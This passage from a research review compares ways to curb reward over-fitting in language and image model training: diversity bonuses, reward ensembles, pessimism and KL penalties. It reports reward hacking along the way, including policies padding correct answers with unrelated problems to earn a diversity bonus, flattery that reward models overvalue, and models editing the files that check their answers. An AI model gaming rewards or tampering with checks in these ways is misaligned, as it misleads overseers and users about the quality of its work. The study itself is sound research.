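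Pessimism penalizes disagreement among reward models, whereas hedging can favor it. Suppose all ten reward models score a safe response 2, while one scores a risky response 10 and the other nine score it 0. The risky response averages 1, and a pessimistic policy never gives it. ROSA's best policy for two responses gives it 31% of the time. When the other response is the safe one, including the risky one raises the set's score by 8 points if the model that scored it 10 is right, and otherwise leaves the set's score unchanged. Nishimori and colleagues use an equivalent example to show that their objective favors rare high rewards.

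A response that exploits a single reward model can also score 10 from that model and 0 from the rest. If the risky response is worthless, ROSA's policy is worth 1.81 to a user who can choose the better of two responses and 1.38 to a user who gets only one, while the pessimistic policy is worth 2 to both. If the risky response is harmful, the user who gets only one response could lose far more.

Pessimism is therefore the better choice when the user gets a single response, a bad response is costly, and there is an alternative that all the reward models rate fairly well. A medical chatbot usually meets the first two conditions.

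Hedging is better than pessimism when a bad response does little harm because someone will discard it, and when the disagreement reflects real possibilities. In the summary example, suppose the two candidate rewards are equally likely and a vague line about both the finding and the recommendation earns 0.4 under either. Scoring each response by its lowest reward selects the vague line, since each specific summary might earn 0. An even mixture of the specific summaries is worth 0.75 on average to a user who sees two samples and can choose between them, and 0.5 to a user who sees one. When people want different things, pessimism about each response can produce answers that nobody likes much.

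Neither approach corrects an error that all the reward models share, and the evidence that pessimism improves on averaging is mixed. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and that taking the lowest score was generally worse. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each mathematics problem. Choosing by the mean gave a correct answer for 10.0% of problems, and both pessimistic rules gave one for 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Their test had little power to distinguish the rules because the model that wrote the answers was right only about 3% of the time.

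## Experiments on whether diversity reduces over-fitting

The clearest test of whether diversity reduces over-fitting is to train policies with and without a diversity term, then compare them at the same proxy reward on a measure that was not used in training.

### Image generators with equal proxy rewards

*GARDO* comes closest to this design. It used GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator, on GenEval prompts such as "a photo of an orange motorcycle and a pink donut". The reward came from an object detector that checked whether each image showed the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Quality was measured by HPSv3, a model trained on human preferences between images, which scored the generator's images for 200 other prompts. HPSv3 was not used in training. The diversity score in the table is the average distance between images for the same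 prompt, multiplied by 100.

| Training | Proxy reward | HPSv3 score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty or division by standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GRPO, KL penalty, no division by standard deviation | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

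Training with ordinary GRPO lowered the generator's HPSv3 score by 2.97 points and made its images noisy, with blurred backgrounds. Full GARDO recovered 2.54 of those points. Without the diversity term it recovered 1.88, so the diversity term added 0.66, about a quarter of the recovery. Most of the rest came from GARDO's selective KL penalty. The penalty applies only to the roughly 10% of images whose proxy scores are suspiciously high compared with those from two other reward models, and GARDO periodically resets the penalty's reference policy to the current policy.

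HPSv3 scores each image separately, so variety alone cannot raise a set's score. The 0.66 points are therefore some evidence that the diversity term reduced exploitation as well as repetition.

The result was similar when the researchers rewarded the generator for rendering text correctly. At proxy rewards of 0.91 to 0.93, the HPSv3 score was 8.11 with ordinary GRPO, 9.22 with GARDO minus its diversity term and 9.75 with full GARDO, so the diversity term supplied about a third of the recovery. Its share was less consistent on PickScore, another preference model that the training didn't use, at 57% on the object task and zero on the text task.

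Leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation helped much less. This change alone raised the HPSv3 score by 0.18 on the object task and 0.21 on the text task.

Full GARDO still over-fitted when training continued. Between steps 600 and 1,400 on the text task, the proxy reward rose from 0.92 to 0.96 while the HPSv3 score fell from 9.75 to 9.51. On both tasks, a plain KL penalty gave a higher HPSv3 score than either GARDO or the untrained generator. But the plain penalty got fewer objects right than GARDO, with a proxy reward of 0.81 after the same 2,000 steps. A developer would therefore choose the plain penalty if only appearance mattered, but has a reason to prefer GARDO if the picture must contain the right objects.

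The diversity term also shrinks positive updates, so some of the benefit might come from learning less from successes, whether or not those successes were unusual. Multiplying every positive advantage by the same constant would be a simple control for this. The paper reports each result as a single figure without an error margin, so a difference of half a point could partly reflect chance.

Another limitation is that both of these rewards are programmed checks, while reward over-fitting concerns learned rewards. The researchers also trained a larger generator, Flux.1-dev, on HPSv2, a learned preference model. GARDO did better than a standard KL-penalised method on rewards not used in training, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the diversity term from the rest of the method.

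When the researchers used a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, GARDO restored quality but only a small part of the lost diversity. Without a penalty, DiffusionNFT reached a proxy reward of 0.94 on the object task, with an HPSv3 score of 5.66 and a diversity of 11.78. With GARDO, it reached a proxy reward of 0.95, and the HPSv3 score rose to 12.17, well above the untrained generator's 9.70. Diversity rose only to 14.57, compared with 21.84 before training, a recovery of about 28% of the loss. Undoing this kind of damage evidently does not require restoring the original diversity.

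### Language models trained to vary their answers

Li and colleagues tested DARLING, which multiplies each response's reward by the share of responses in its group that differ from it in meaning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real users, using the open reward model Athene-RM-8B. On AlpacaEval, DARLING won 55.2% of comparisons after adjusting for length, against 48.7% for GRPO. On EQ-Bench's creative writing test, it was rated 905, against 659 for GRPO. On NoveltyBench, a test of variety, it averaged 5.49 distinct responses per prompt, against 2.08 for GRPO and 5.28 for the model before this training.

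DARLING also differs from this version of GRPO by not dividing by the group's standard deviation. Li and colleagues tested the two changes separately. The table includes results for creative writing prompts from ArenaHard, another benchmark on which a language model compares answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard, creative writing | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
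| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Diversity term with the division | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| DARLING (both changes) | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Dropping the division accounts for 3.8 of the 6.4 points that DARLING gained on AlpacaEval, which leaves 2.6 for the diversity term. On ArenaHard, where the margins of error are about three to four points in each direction, either change alone produced nearly all of the gain, and making both added nothing measurable. On ArenaHard's hard prompts, DARLING scored 31.1% and GRPO 33.9%, a difference that the margins of error could explain. DARLING's most striking gain was on EQ-Bench, but the tests of each change alone did not cover that benchmark, so the diversity term's share of the gain is unknown.

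More varied responses were not always better. Li and colleagues also trained the model with Lanchantin and colleagues' diverse preference pairs and, separately, with a version of GRPO that favours improbable responses. These methods produced 4.34 and 3.53 distinct responses, well above GRPO's 2.08, but won only 43.5% and 45.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons. The preference-pair method does not use GRPO, so its lower score may have other causes. A version of DARLING that rewards unusual word sequences instead of different meanings scored 53.8% on AlpacaEval and 71.9% on ArenaHard's creative prompts, with only 3.59 distinct responses. Its answers were about as good as DARLING's by these measures, but varied much less in meaning.

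### Better exploration without less exploitation

Training on varied responses may have produced DARLING's gains by helping the model find better answers, rather than by reducing over-fitting. GRPO also improved the model on all these benchmarks, so there was no visible decline for diversity to prevent.

Suppose a policy writes a dull story 99% of the time, with a true reward of 1, and a good story 1% of the time, with a true reward of 3. The reward model is correct except that it adds a point for a stock phrase that lowers the true reward by 0.5. A group of eight responses includes the good story only about 8% of the time, so with ordinary training the policy may settle on the dull story before it learns much about the good one. A diversity bonus could keep the policy producing the good story for longer.

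| Final policy | Proxy reward | True reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull story with the phrase | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Good story with the phrase | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The second policy is much better, but it exploits the reward model in every response, as the first does. A benchmark that measures only quality would show a gain of 2 points but not that the exploit remained. Comparing the benchmark result with the reward model's score would reveal the exploit, but the main results for DARLING do not include that score.

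DARLING's results in mathematics support the exploration account. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on problems with checkable answers, where the reward has few errors for a policy to exploit. Averaged over four competition benchmarks, DARLING beat GRPO on a single attempt by 3.5 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. With 128 attempts, the gains were 7.6 and 10.2 points, and they were largest on the hardest benchmark. Removing the division by the standard deviation cannot explain these gains, because it made little difference when answers were scored only as right or wrong. Diversity can therefore improve a policy substantially even when there is almost no over-fitting to reduce.

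The choice of judges also limits what these results show about over-fitting. GPT-4o judged AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged EQ-Bench. If GPT-4o shares some of Athene's biases, a policy that exploits those biases will also score well with GPT-4o. AlpacaEval corrects for length and ArenaHard for length and formatting, but neither corrects for subtler habits such as a confident tone. On EQ-Bench, DARLING's biggest advantages were in being interesting and original and in avoiding cliché. These are real merits in a story, but a bonus for unusual responses could raise these scores even if the policy exploited its reward model as much as before.

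### Curiosity at similar rewards

Sun and colleagues compare models that are more closely matched in proxy reward, although they did not set out to test over-fitting. Their curiosity bonus rewards unlikely tokens that lead to text unfamiliar to a small predictor network. They trained four models on UltraFeedback, a set of preference comparisons for instruction following, and scored them with the reward model used in training. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers out of 10 on MT-Bench, a separate set of conversation questions.

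| Model | Proxy reward, ordinary RLHF | Proxy reward, curiosity | MT-Bench, ordinary RLHF | MT-Bench, curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | −1.01 | −0.90 | 5.35 | 5.68 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.63 | 0.62 | 5.75 | 5.96 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 3.71 | 4.18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.35 | 1.43 | 5.98 | 6.08 |

For Gemma-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, curiosity slightly lowered the proxy reward and raised the MT-Bench score by 0.21 and 0.47 respectively. This could reflect either reduced over-fitting or better generalisation to new questions, because the proxy rewards come from UltraFeedback prompts and the scores from MT-Bench. Scoring the MT-Bench answers with the training reward model as well would have made the comparison much more useful. Human raters compared only the variety of the responses, so the evidence on quality depends on GPT-4.

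The bonus restored only part of the variety that RLHF had removed. For Gemma-2B on Reddit summaries, it recovered 37% of the loss in distinct word sequences and 18% of the loss in diversity of meaning. When Sun and colleagues gave the bonus at every token instead of at roughly one in five, diversity stayed about the same and the proxy reward fell from 0.95 to 0.88.

None of these language-model studies tested a diversity bonus against a gold reward. GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment compared policies at similar proxy rewards, but used a second reward model that had not supplied the training labels. Their later experiment with eight judges tested hedging between rewards rather than a diversity bonus.

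A gold-reward test would have to record gold scores throughout several runs with and without the bonus, and continue each run past its peak.

### Newer image studies

DRIFT, a training method for image generators by Liu and colleagues, combines a diversity bonus with two other changes. It adds random noise to the representation of each prompt, and it updates the generator on a cluster of similar images chosen from a larger sample. The rewards were PickScore and HPSv2, both learned from human preferences. With PickScore as the reward and Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the generator, GRPO reached a normalised reward of 0.59 and a diversity of 0.38, while DRIFT reached 0.92 and 0.57. The untrained generator's diversity was 0.75.

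This is good evidence that a generator can keep more variety while earning more reward. It is little evidence about over-fitting, because the reported reward is the one used in training, and over-fitting would raise it too. The researchers had two preference models and could have scored the PickScore-trained images with HPSv2 and the HPSv2-trained images with PickScore. The published tables include only scores from the model used to train each generator.

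They measured how far the images had moved from the untrained generator's using FID, a standard distance between sets of images. Compared with the average of the other training methods, DRIFT's images were slightly further away with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 5% to 9% closer with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. FID depends partly on variety, and an improved image can also differ from the originals, so FID is a poor measure of quality.

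When Liu and colleagues tested DRIFT's parts separately, the diversity bonus alone raised reward by 55% compared with ordinary training. Diversity did not slow optimisation here, so any protection it gave could not have worked like early stopping. A generator that finds high rewards more easily may also find exploits more easily, so an independent measure is even more necessary.

Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) used two such measures in *iADD*, whose method has no diversity bonus. The image generator it trains starts from random noise and removes it in many steps. iADD trains only a few of these steps at first and adds more later. During sampling, it also drops unpromising partial images and copies promising ones, so several finished images can branch from the same good start.

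One experiment used reinforcement learning to train a generator of room layouts to place a television stand facing a bed. At the same average reward, standard reinforcement learning raised the collision rate, which measures furniture overlap, from the untrained generator's 53.9% to 63.4%. iADD raised it to 59.2%, avoiding about 44% of the increase. Overlap is calculated geometrically, so a judge's bias cannot explain the result. But the reward was also a hand-written rule, based on position and direction, so the experiment does not show how well iADD works when a reward model makes errors.

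Neupane and colleagues also asked 40 people to choose the best image for each of 30 prompts without knowing which method had made each one. Participants preferred iADD's images more often than those from two other reinforcement learning methods. iADD's images also scored higher on the training reward, CLIPScore, a learned measure of how well an image matches its prompt. Higher reward alongside higher human approval is encouraging, but the experiment does not show that variety caused the improvement. iADD also updates fewer steps, which restricts how much the generator can change and could limit exploitation for the same reason that a KL penalty does.

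### Rival remedies

The evidence from gold-reward experiments is stronger for reward ensembles than for diversity bonuses. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a 7-billion-parameter reward model for the gold scores, five smaller models as the ensemble, and a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. Some of its experiments reversed 25% of the training labels at random to imitate disagreement between human raters.

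The best-of-n experiments drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Compared with the average single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, prevented any visible decline in the gold score, but averaging the scores did not when labels were noisy.

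In reinforcement learning with PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced over-fitting on their own and eliminated it when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which barely affected the final gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent over-fitting, and this lowered performance considerably. Ensembles also helped when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy.

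These results are probably better than a developer should expect with human data. Randomly reversed labels do not give every reward model the same bias, whereas human raters may consistently favour long or confident answers. Eisenstein and colleagues' policies, for example, exploited a preference for lists that all the reward models in an ensemble shared. Even so, the experiment measured gold reward directly and tracked it as optimisation increased, which none of the diversity studies above did for a language model.

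*GARDO* allows a rough comparison between the two approaches, because its selective KL penalty depends on disagreement between reward models. The penalty supplied most of the recovery on the object task, but the comparison may favour it, since the diversity term had less lost performance left to recover. The researchers tested the diversity term alone only in a toy problem, where it helped a small generator find several separate regions of high reward.

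KL penalties are simpler, but the right weight is hard to predict. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) found in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that a weight of 10 worked well for one image generator and broke another, which did best at 0.1. Each weight they tried took 32 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Findings on variety also conflict. Sun and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty made responses more varied and lowered the proxy reward, whereas Kirk and colleagues found that it reduced variety.

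Jena and colleagues suggest restoring variety after training instead. Their method uses the original generator for the early steps, which settle an image's overall composition, and shifts towards the trained generator for the later steps, which add detail. People in their user study found the resulting images more varied and better than those from the trained generator alone. Jena and colleagues also claim to prove that reward hacking is inevitable without a restraint, but their proof is about mode collapse, not over-fitting.

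Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, address extrapolation. They train the reward model to predict both a score and the next token in its preference data. If the policy chooses a token that this next-token prediction rules out, training assigns it the lowest possible value. Other tokens keep their ordinary values, so the policy can move far from the reference policy as long as it stays within the kind of text the reward model has seen. A network's predicted probabilities are never exactly zero, so in practice the method needs a cut-off below which a token counts as ruled out.

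The researchers collected responses produced during training, paired each with one from the initial policy, and checked whether the proxy and gold models scored the same response higher. The models agreed on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only familiar choices and on 58.1% when they included unfamiliar ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the proxy's advantage over chance was about two-thirds smaller with unfamiliar choices. Responses with unfamiliar choices became more common as training went on. The researchers report that their method prevented over-fitting, as measured by the gold model, better than the alternatives they tried.

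This finding suggests that rewarding diversity could make the proxy's scores less reliable. If a diversity bonus raised the share of a policy's responses containing unfamiliar choices from 20% to 50%, the proxy's agreement with the gold model would fall from 72% to 67% at the accuracies above. A bonus for variety within familiar text would avoid this, so the two methods could work together, but Dai and colleagues did not test that combination.

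### The evidence side by side

The last column of the table lists the main reasons why a reported gain might not mean that response diversity reduced over-fitting.

| Method | Design | Held-out measure | Effect | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARDO | Diversity term added at nearly equal proxy reward | HPSv3 preference model | +0.66 on objects, +0.53 on text | Programmed rewards; smaller positive updates; no error margins |
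| DARLING, chat | Same reward model; proxy rewards not matched | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +2.6 points on AlpacaEval from the diversity term | Better exploration; biases shared with the judges |
| DARLING, mathematics | Same checkable reward | New competition problems | +3.5 and +1.9 points on one attempt | Little reward error to exploit |
| Curiosity bonus | Similar proxy rewards in four models | MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 | +0.10 to +0.47 out of 10 | Different prompts for the two scores; one judge |
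| DRIFT | Diversity bonus with two other changes | Distance from the untrained generator's images | Mixed | Main results use the training reward |
| iADD, room layouts | Equal average reward | Furniture collisions | 59.2% against 63.4% | No diversity bonus; restricted updates |
| iADD, images | Best version from each method | Blind human choices | Preferred to two rival methods | Unequal proxy rewards; restricted updates |
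| Reward ensembles | Five reward models against one | Gold reward model | Up to about 75% higher final score with best-of-n | No test of response diversity; random label noise |
| Behaviour-supported regularisation | Lowest value for unfamiliar choices | Gold reward model | Less over-fitting than the alternatives tested | No test of response diversity |

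## How policies exploit the diversity measure itself

Developers add a diversity bonus because their reward model measures quality imperfectly, but the bonus relies on an imperfect measure of variety, which a policy can also over-fit. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the GSM8K mathematics problems. The training rewarded correct final answers and added the determinant bonus, which favours responses whose embeddings point in different directions. The policy learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text.

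In one example, the policy had to work out how many coins Gretchen has in total if she has 70 gold coins, 30 more than her silver coins. It correctly answered 110, then started on a multiple-choice problem about the last digits of sums of powers of 5. The extra text didn't lower the reward, which depended only on the final answer, and it made the response's embedding less similar to those of the other responses.

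The researchers tried multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the prompt, so that off-topic text would receive less reward. The policy then produced text that was superficially on topic. For example, after calculating that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to 5 hours, it generated a second problem, about how long Bobby has to walk his dog, and solved that too.

This exploit did not appear when a reward model supplied the reward. The researchers attribute this to the reward model scoring the entire response, so that irrelevant text lowers the score. They therefore used a reward model in their main experiments, even for mathematics.

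A reward model gives this protection only if extra text lowers its score by more than it raises the diversity bonus. With groups of four and a diversity weight of 1, a response's bonus is ln(5/4) ≈ 0.22 if all four responses are identical and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if its embedding is at right angles to the others. Extra text can therefore raise the bonus by as much as 0.47. Because the researchers divide scores by an empirical maximum, extra text can still increase the total reward if it lowers the score by less than 47% of that maximum. An unrelated mathematics problem probably lowers the score by more than that, but other additions, such as compliments, can leave it unchanged or raise it.

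A strong enough bonus can also outweigh damage that the reward model does detect. This probably explains why quality collapsed when the researchers added only a tenth of the identity matrix. That setting raises the possible gain from 0.47 to 2.12, and the average reward-model score on an instruction-following task fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

### Bonuses that favour worse policies

Multiplying reward by diversity can also rank a worse policy above a better one, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out. For example, a policy with an average reward of 0.5 and a diversity of 1 would score 0.5, while one with an average reward of 1 and a diversity of 0.1 would score 0.1.

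DARLING can produce such a ranking. Suppose a question has one correct answer, which earns a reward of 1, and wrong answers earn 0. If k of the eight responses in a group are correct, DARLING multiplies the reward of each correct one by (8 − k)/7, so the group's total reward is k(8 − k)/7. This total is 2.29 for four correct responses, 1 for seven and 0 for eight.

Training does not necessarily move towards the policy with the highest total reward. DARLING's update treats each response's diversity as fixed, although it changes with the policy. GX-Chen and colleagues criticise this as a bias, but it helps here because a wrong answer earns 0 however unusual it is, so training keeps making the correct answer more likely.

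A learned reward model usually gives wrong answers some reward, so DARLING can settle on a mixture of correct and wrong answers, as it did with the flattery and the critique. If there is only one wrong answer and the reward model scores it half as high as the correct one, a third of the responses stay wrong.

Other methods multiply a group's average reward by the fraction of its responses that are distinct. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the policy that maximizes this score may give some wrong answers. Suppose a question has two correct answers and the group has four responses. Two copies of each correct answer score 1 × 2/4 = 0.5. Replacing one copy with a wrong answer raises the score to 0.75 × 3/4 ≈ 0.56.

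Adding the bonus to the reward can avoid these distortions, but only if the bonus's weight, α, is appropriate for the scale of the rewards. Suppose the bonus is α times the share of other responses that differ, and a question has one correct answer, with reward 1, and many different wrong ones, with reward 0. In a large group, each wrong answer receives about α in total, while a correct answer with probability p receives 1 + α(1 − p). These totals are equal at p = 1/α, so the policy settles on the correct answer when α is at most 1, but gives it only 10% of the time when α is 10.

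Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the diversity weight α by ten, so a weight that works with one reward model may be far too weak or too strong with another. DARLING avoids this problem by multiplying the reward by the diversity score instead of adding the two.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) tested additive bonuses on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, which answered each prompt in several numbered roles. A bonus weight of 1 made the answers slightly more varied. Weights of 10 and 100 made them much more varied but lowered the model's accuracy on general benchmarks when it answered in those roles.

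DRIFT, the image-generation method by Liu and colleagues, handles the difference in scale between reward and diversity by computing a separate advantage for each before adding them. But it divides each advantage by its own standard deviation, so it amplifies trivial differences in both.

### Caps and bonuses for correct answers

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, combine several safeguards when training language models on mathematics. They cap the diversity bonus, reduce its weight as training goes on and give it only to responses with the correct final answer.

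Restricting the diversity bonus to correct answers matters most on hard problems. If all eight responses in a group are wrong, a bonus that also applied to wrong answers would be the only difference between their rewards, and the policy would learn to produce unusual wrong answers.

The experiments fit this explanation. When Hu and colleagues gave the bonus to all responses or only to wrong ones, test accuracy fell sharply and the responses became extremely long, which gave them more room to differ. A length penalty stopped the growth in length, but accuracy stayed poor. Giving the bonus only to correct responses avoided both problems.

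This rule would not have disqualified the responses about Gretchen and Bobby, because their final answers were correct. One of Hu and colleagues' diversity measures is the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response in the group. A correct solution with three formulas scores 0 if other responses also use all three. Adding an unrelated problem with three new formulas raises its score to 0.5.

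Easy problems also give the policy a strong incentive to pad its answers. When all eight responses are correct, only the diversity bonus varies, and GRPO amplifies even small differences in it.

Once all responses reach the cap, their rewards are equal again and further padding gains nothing. This may be one reason Hu and colleagues' policies did not have the problem seen on GSM8K, although the two studies also used different models and diversity measures.

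Liu and colleagues cap the diversity bonus in DRIFT because noisy, low-quality images can look extremely different from the rest of their group, and without a cap a few of them could dominate the update. When the cap was very low, the bonus reached it early in training and stopped distinguishing between images, so diversity decayed quickly.

### Shaping that should leave the best policy unchanged

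Liu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both also offer a theoretical guarantee. They warn that simply adding diversity to the reward can change which policy is best. They therefore define the bonus as the change in diversity at each step:

step bonus = γ d(next state) − d(current state).

A state is a partly finished image or response, d is its diversity within the group, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. According to the theorem, the same policies are optimal with and without the bonus, whatever its weight λ.

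The idea comes from earlier work on reward shaping. With γ = 1, a policy gains the bonus when it enters a diverse state and loses the same amount when it leaves. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γ^T d(final state) − d(first state).

Both papers set the diversity of the first state to zero, so the total is γ^T times the diversity of the finished image or response. At γ = 1, the total equals the simple bonus that the papers warn against.

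The guarantee fails because the diversity d is still positive when the process ends, so the remaining bonus is never cancelled. The proof subtracts λd from the value of every state. For a finished image, this is valid only if d is zero, because the image has no future rewards and its value is therefore zero with or without the bonus.

Suppose one image has a reward of 1 and a diversity of 0.1, and another has a reward of 0.9 and a diversity of 0.5. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, their totals are 1.1 and 1.4, so the bonus changes which image is best. Setting the final diversity to zero would restore the guarantee, but every image would then receive the same total bonus, so the bonus would no longer favour varied images.

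The theorem also assumes that d depends only on the state. But an image's diversity depends on the other images in its group, and therefore on the policy that produced them. An unusual image stops being unusual as the policy learns to make more images like it.

DRIFT and the method from Hu and colleagues can still work, but as ordinary bonuses that need a carefully chosen weight. Liu and colleagues found that a large weight (λ) slowed progress on the main reward, as an ordinary bonus would.

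Even a valid guarantee would not help against reward over-fitting, because the theorem concerns the best policy for the proxy reward. If the reward model scores an exploit highest, that policy always gives the exploit. A bonus can favour a sound answer that the reward model scores too low only by changing which policy is best.

### Quality thresholds

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so developers who want to limit the bonus to good responses need another way to judge quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses a reward model. For each prompt, the researchers scored five responses from the initial policy and set a threshold:

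threshold = lowest score + a × (highest score − mean score),

where a is a constant. With scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a = 0.5, the threshold is 2. During training, the policy answers each prompt in six numbered roles. A response that reaches the threshold earns a bonus for its distance from the most similar of the other five, and a response below it earns no bonus.

This prevents the policy from earning the bonus with nonsense, provided the reward model scores nonsense poorly. Rewarding diversity alone produced the most varied responses of any version tested, but accuracy collapsed when the model answered in its roles.

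The reward for quality also levels off above the threshold. In the example, if the levelling-off is scaled by the gap between the mean and lowest scores, a score of 4 earns 76% of the maximum quality reward and a score of 6 earns 96%. The policy therefore gains less from extreme scores, which could reduce over-fitting even without a diversity bonus.

The threshold did not always prevent quality from falling. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, training raised its quality score on NoveltyBench from 4.58 to 5.47. When it reasoned before answering, training raised the average distance between its answers from 0.26 to 0.80 but lowered their quality from 4.90 to 3.39. GLM-4-9B's quality score also fell, from 4.14 to 2.70. The researchers report higher average accuracy on general benchmarks for every model they trained, but they tested single answers without a role, so these results do not show whether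 the varied answers were good.

Variety can make answers less suitable. For example, when asked six times for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* every time. In its six roles, the trained model named *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Great Gatsby*. Four of these are less obvious answers than the two classics, and all four have "night" in the title.

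The researchers also needed separate penalties for excessive length, for using the wrong language and for formatting faults. In some cases, removing the language penalty led the policy to mix languages, and quality fell. The threshold alone apparently did not prevent this. Developers must know about an exploit in advance to add a penalty for it.

*GARDO* adjusts only positive advantages, so the group's average score acts as the threshold. In the paper's toy problem, GARDO was the only method tested that found every region of high reward, including one where the reference model's probability density was only a tenth of that in the others. The reward in that problem defined success, so a rare response with a high score was good. A learned reward model can also give high scores to rare responses that are bad.

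### When the reward model decides what passes

The business-plan example shows how a threshold can fail. Two of the four responses below are flattery and two are sound critiques. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example uses the reward model's score directly, sets the threshold at 2 and adds four times the nearest-neighbour distance as the bonus. Neither calculation divides by the group's standard deviation.

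| | Flattery about the pricing | Flattery about the team | Critique of the cash flow | Blunter critique of the cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Reward-model score | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bonus | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Advantage without the bonus | +0.75 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| Advantage with the bonus | +1.19 | +1.19 | −0.49 | −1.89 |
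| Advantage under GARDO's rule | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.25 | −1.25 |

Both flattering replies pass the threshold, and they earn most of the bonus because they praise different things. The blunter critique is as sound as the other critique but earns no bonus because the reward model scores it too low. The bonus therefore increases the policy's incentive to flatter.

If the two flattering replies were paraphrases with a distance of 0.03, each would earn a bonus of only 0.12. Praising different parts of the plan raises each bonus by 0.96, so training rewards the policy for continuing to flatter while varying what it praises. GARDO's rule has the same weakness in a milder form. It gives flattery a smaller advantage than ordinary training does, but that advantage is 0.20 when the replies praise different things and only 0.02 when they are paraphrases.

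An accurate judge of quality would help, but not enough at this weight. If people decided which responses qualified, both critiques would get a bonus of 0.40 and the flattering replies would get none. The flattering replies would still have an advantage of +0.55 each, because the reward model's score remains part of the reward. The better-scored critique would overtake them only if the bonus were more than ten times the distance.

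Raising the threshold to 2.5 makes the problem worse, because only the flattery then qualifies for the bonus. A threshold based on the training reward model can exclude bad responses that the model scores low, but the responses it overvalues most are the most likely to pass.

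## Varied responses as a way to find and correct reward-model errors

Correcting a reward model's errors usually takes new human comparisons, and people can only compare responses that some model has produced. A more varied policy produces more kinds of response, including more of the ones that the reward model scores wrongly. Developers can help correct these errors by having people label those responses and retraining the reward model on the labels. If the reward model stays fixed, training reinforces the exploits that the more varied policy finds.

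### Exploring against a fixed reward

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained policies against fixed language-model judges and recorded when each kind of exploit took hold, meaning that its share of test answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive evaluations. In one run, the policy produced 5 exploiting responses in 76,800 samples, and no exploit took hold. If a diversity method had raised their share to 1%, the same run would have contained about 768 of them, and training would have reinforced those that the judge accepted.

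Exploits also competed with one another. Judging by the other runs, nine of them had enough exposure to take hold, but in each case the policy learned an exploit with more exposure instead. A diversity bonus that moved the policy away from that exploit could let one of the nine take hold.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a similar dependence on what the policy already does. Models solved number puzzles and could cheat by editing the files that checked their answers. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to cheat only after fine-tuning on examples that included cheating, and after reinforcement learning it cheated about 96% of the time. A 3-billion-parameter model found exploits without such examples and came to cheat about 60% of the time. A program computed the reward here, but a fixed reward model would reinforce a newly found exploit in the same way.

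Exploration does not reliably lead an agent past an exploit to a better policy. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested agents in small grid worlds, one of which contained an unsafe shortcut with a high reward. When the prompt told the agent to consider unexplored regions and question the obvious move, its behaviour became more varied at first, but once it found the shortcut, it settled on the same unsafe policy as an agent without the instruction. A strong entropy bonus made the agent's output incoherent.

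### The case for exploring less

The opposite proposal is to keep the policy from finding exploits. A 2025 Alignment Forum post, *a quick list of reward hacking interventions*, lists reducing the model's exploration or creativity so that it is less likely to try an unintended behaviour. The post credits the idea to Google DeepMind's approach to safety.

However, less exploration also makes good answers harder to find. Suppose a policy gives an ordinary answer 98.9% of the time, an excellent one 1% and an exploit 0.1%. Halving the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly responses are chosen, squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to one.

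| Expected number in 76,800 samples | Normal temperature | Half the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent answer | 768 | 8 |
| Exploit | 77 | 0.08 |

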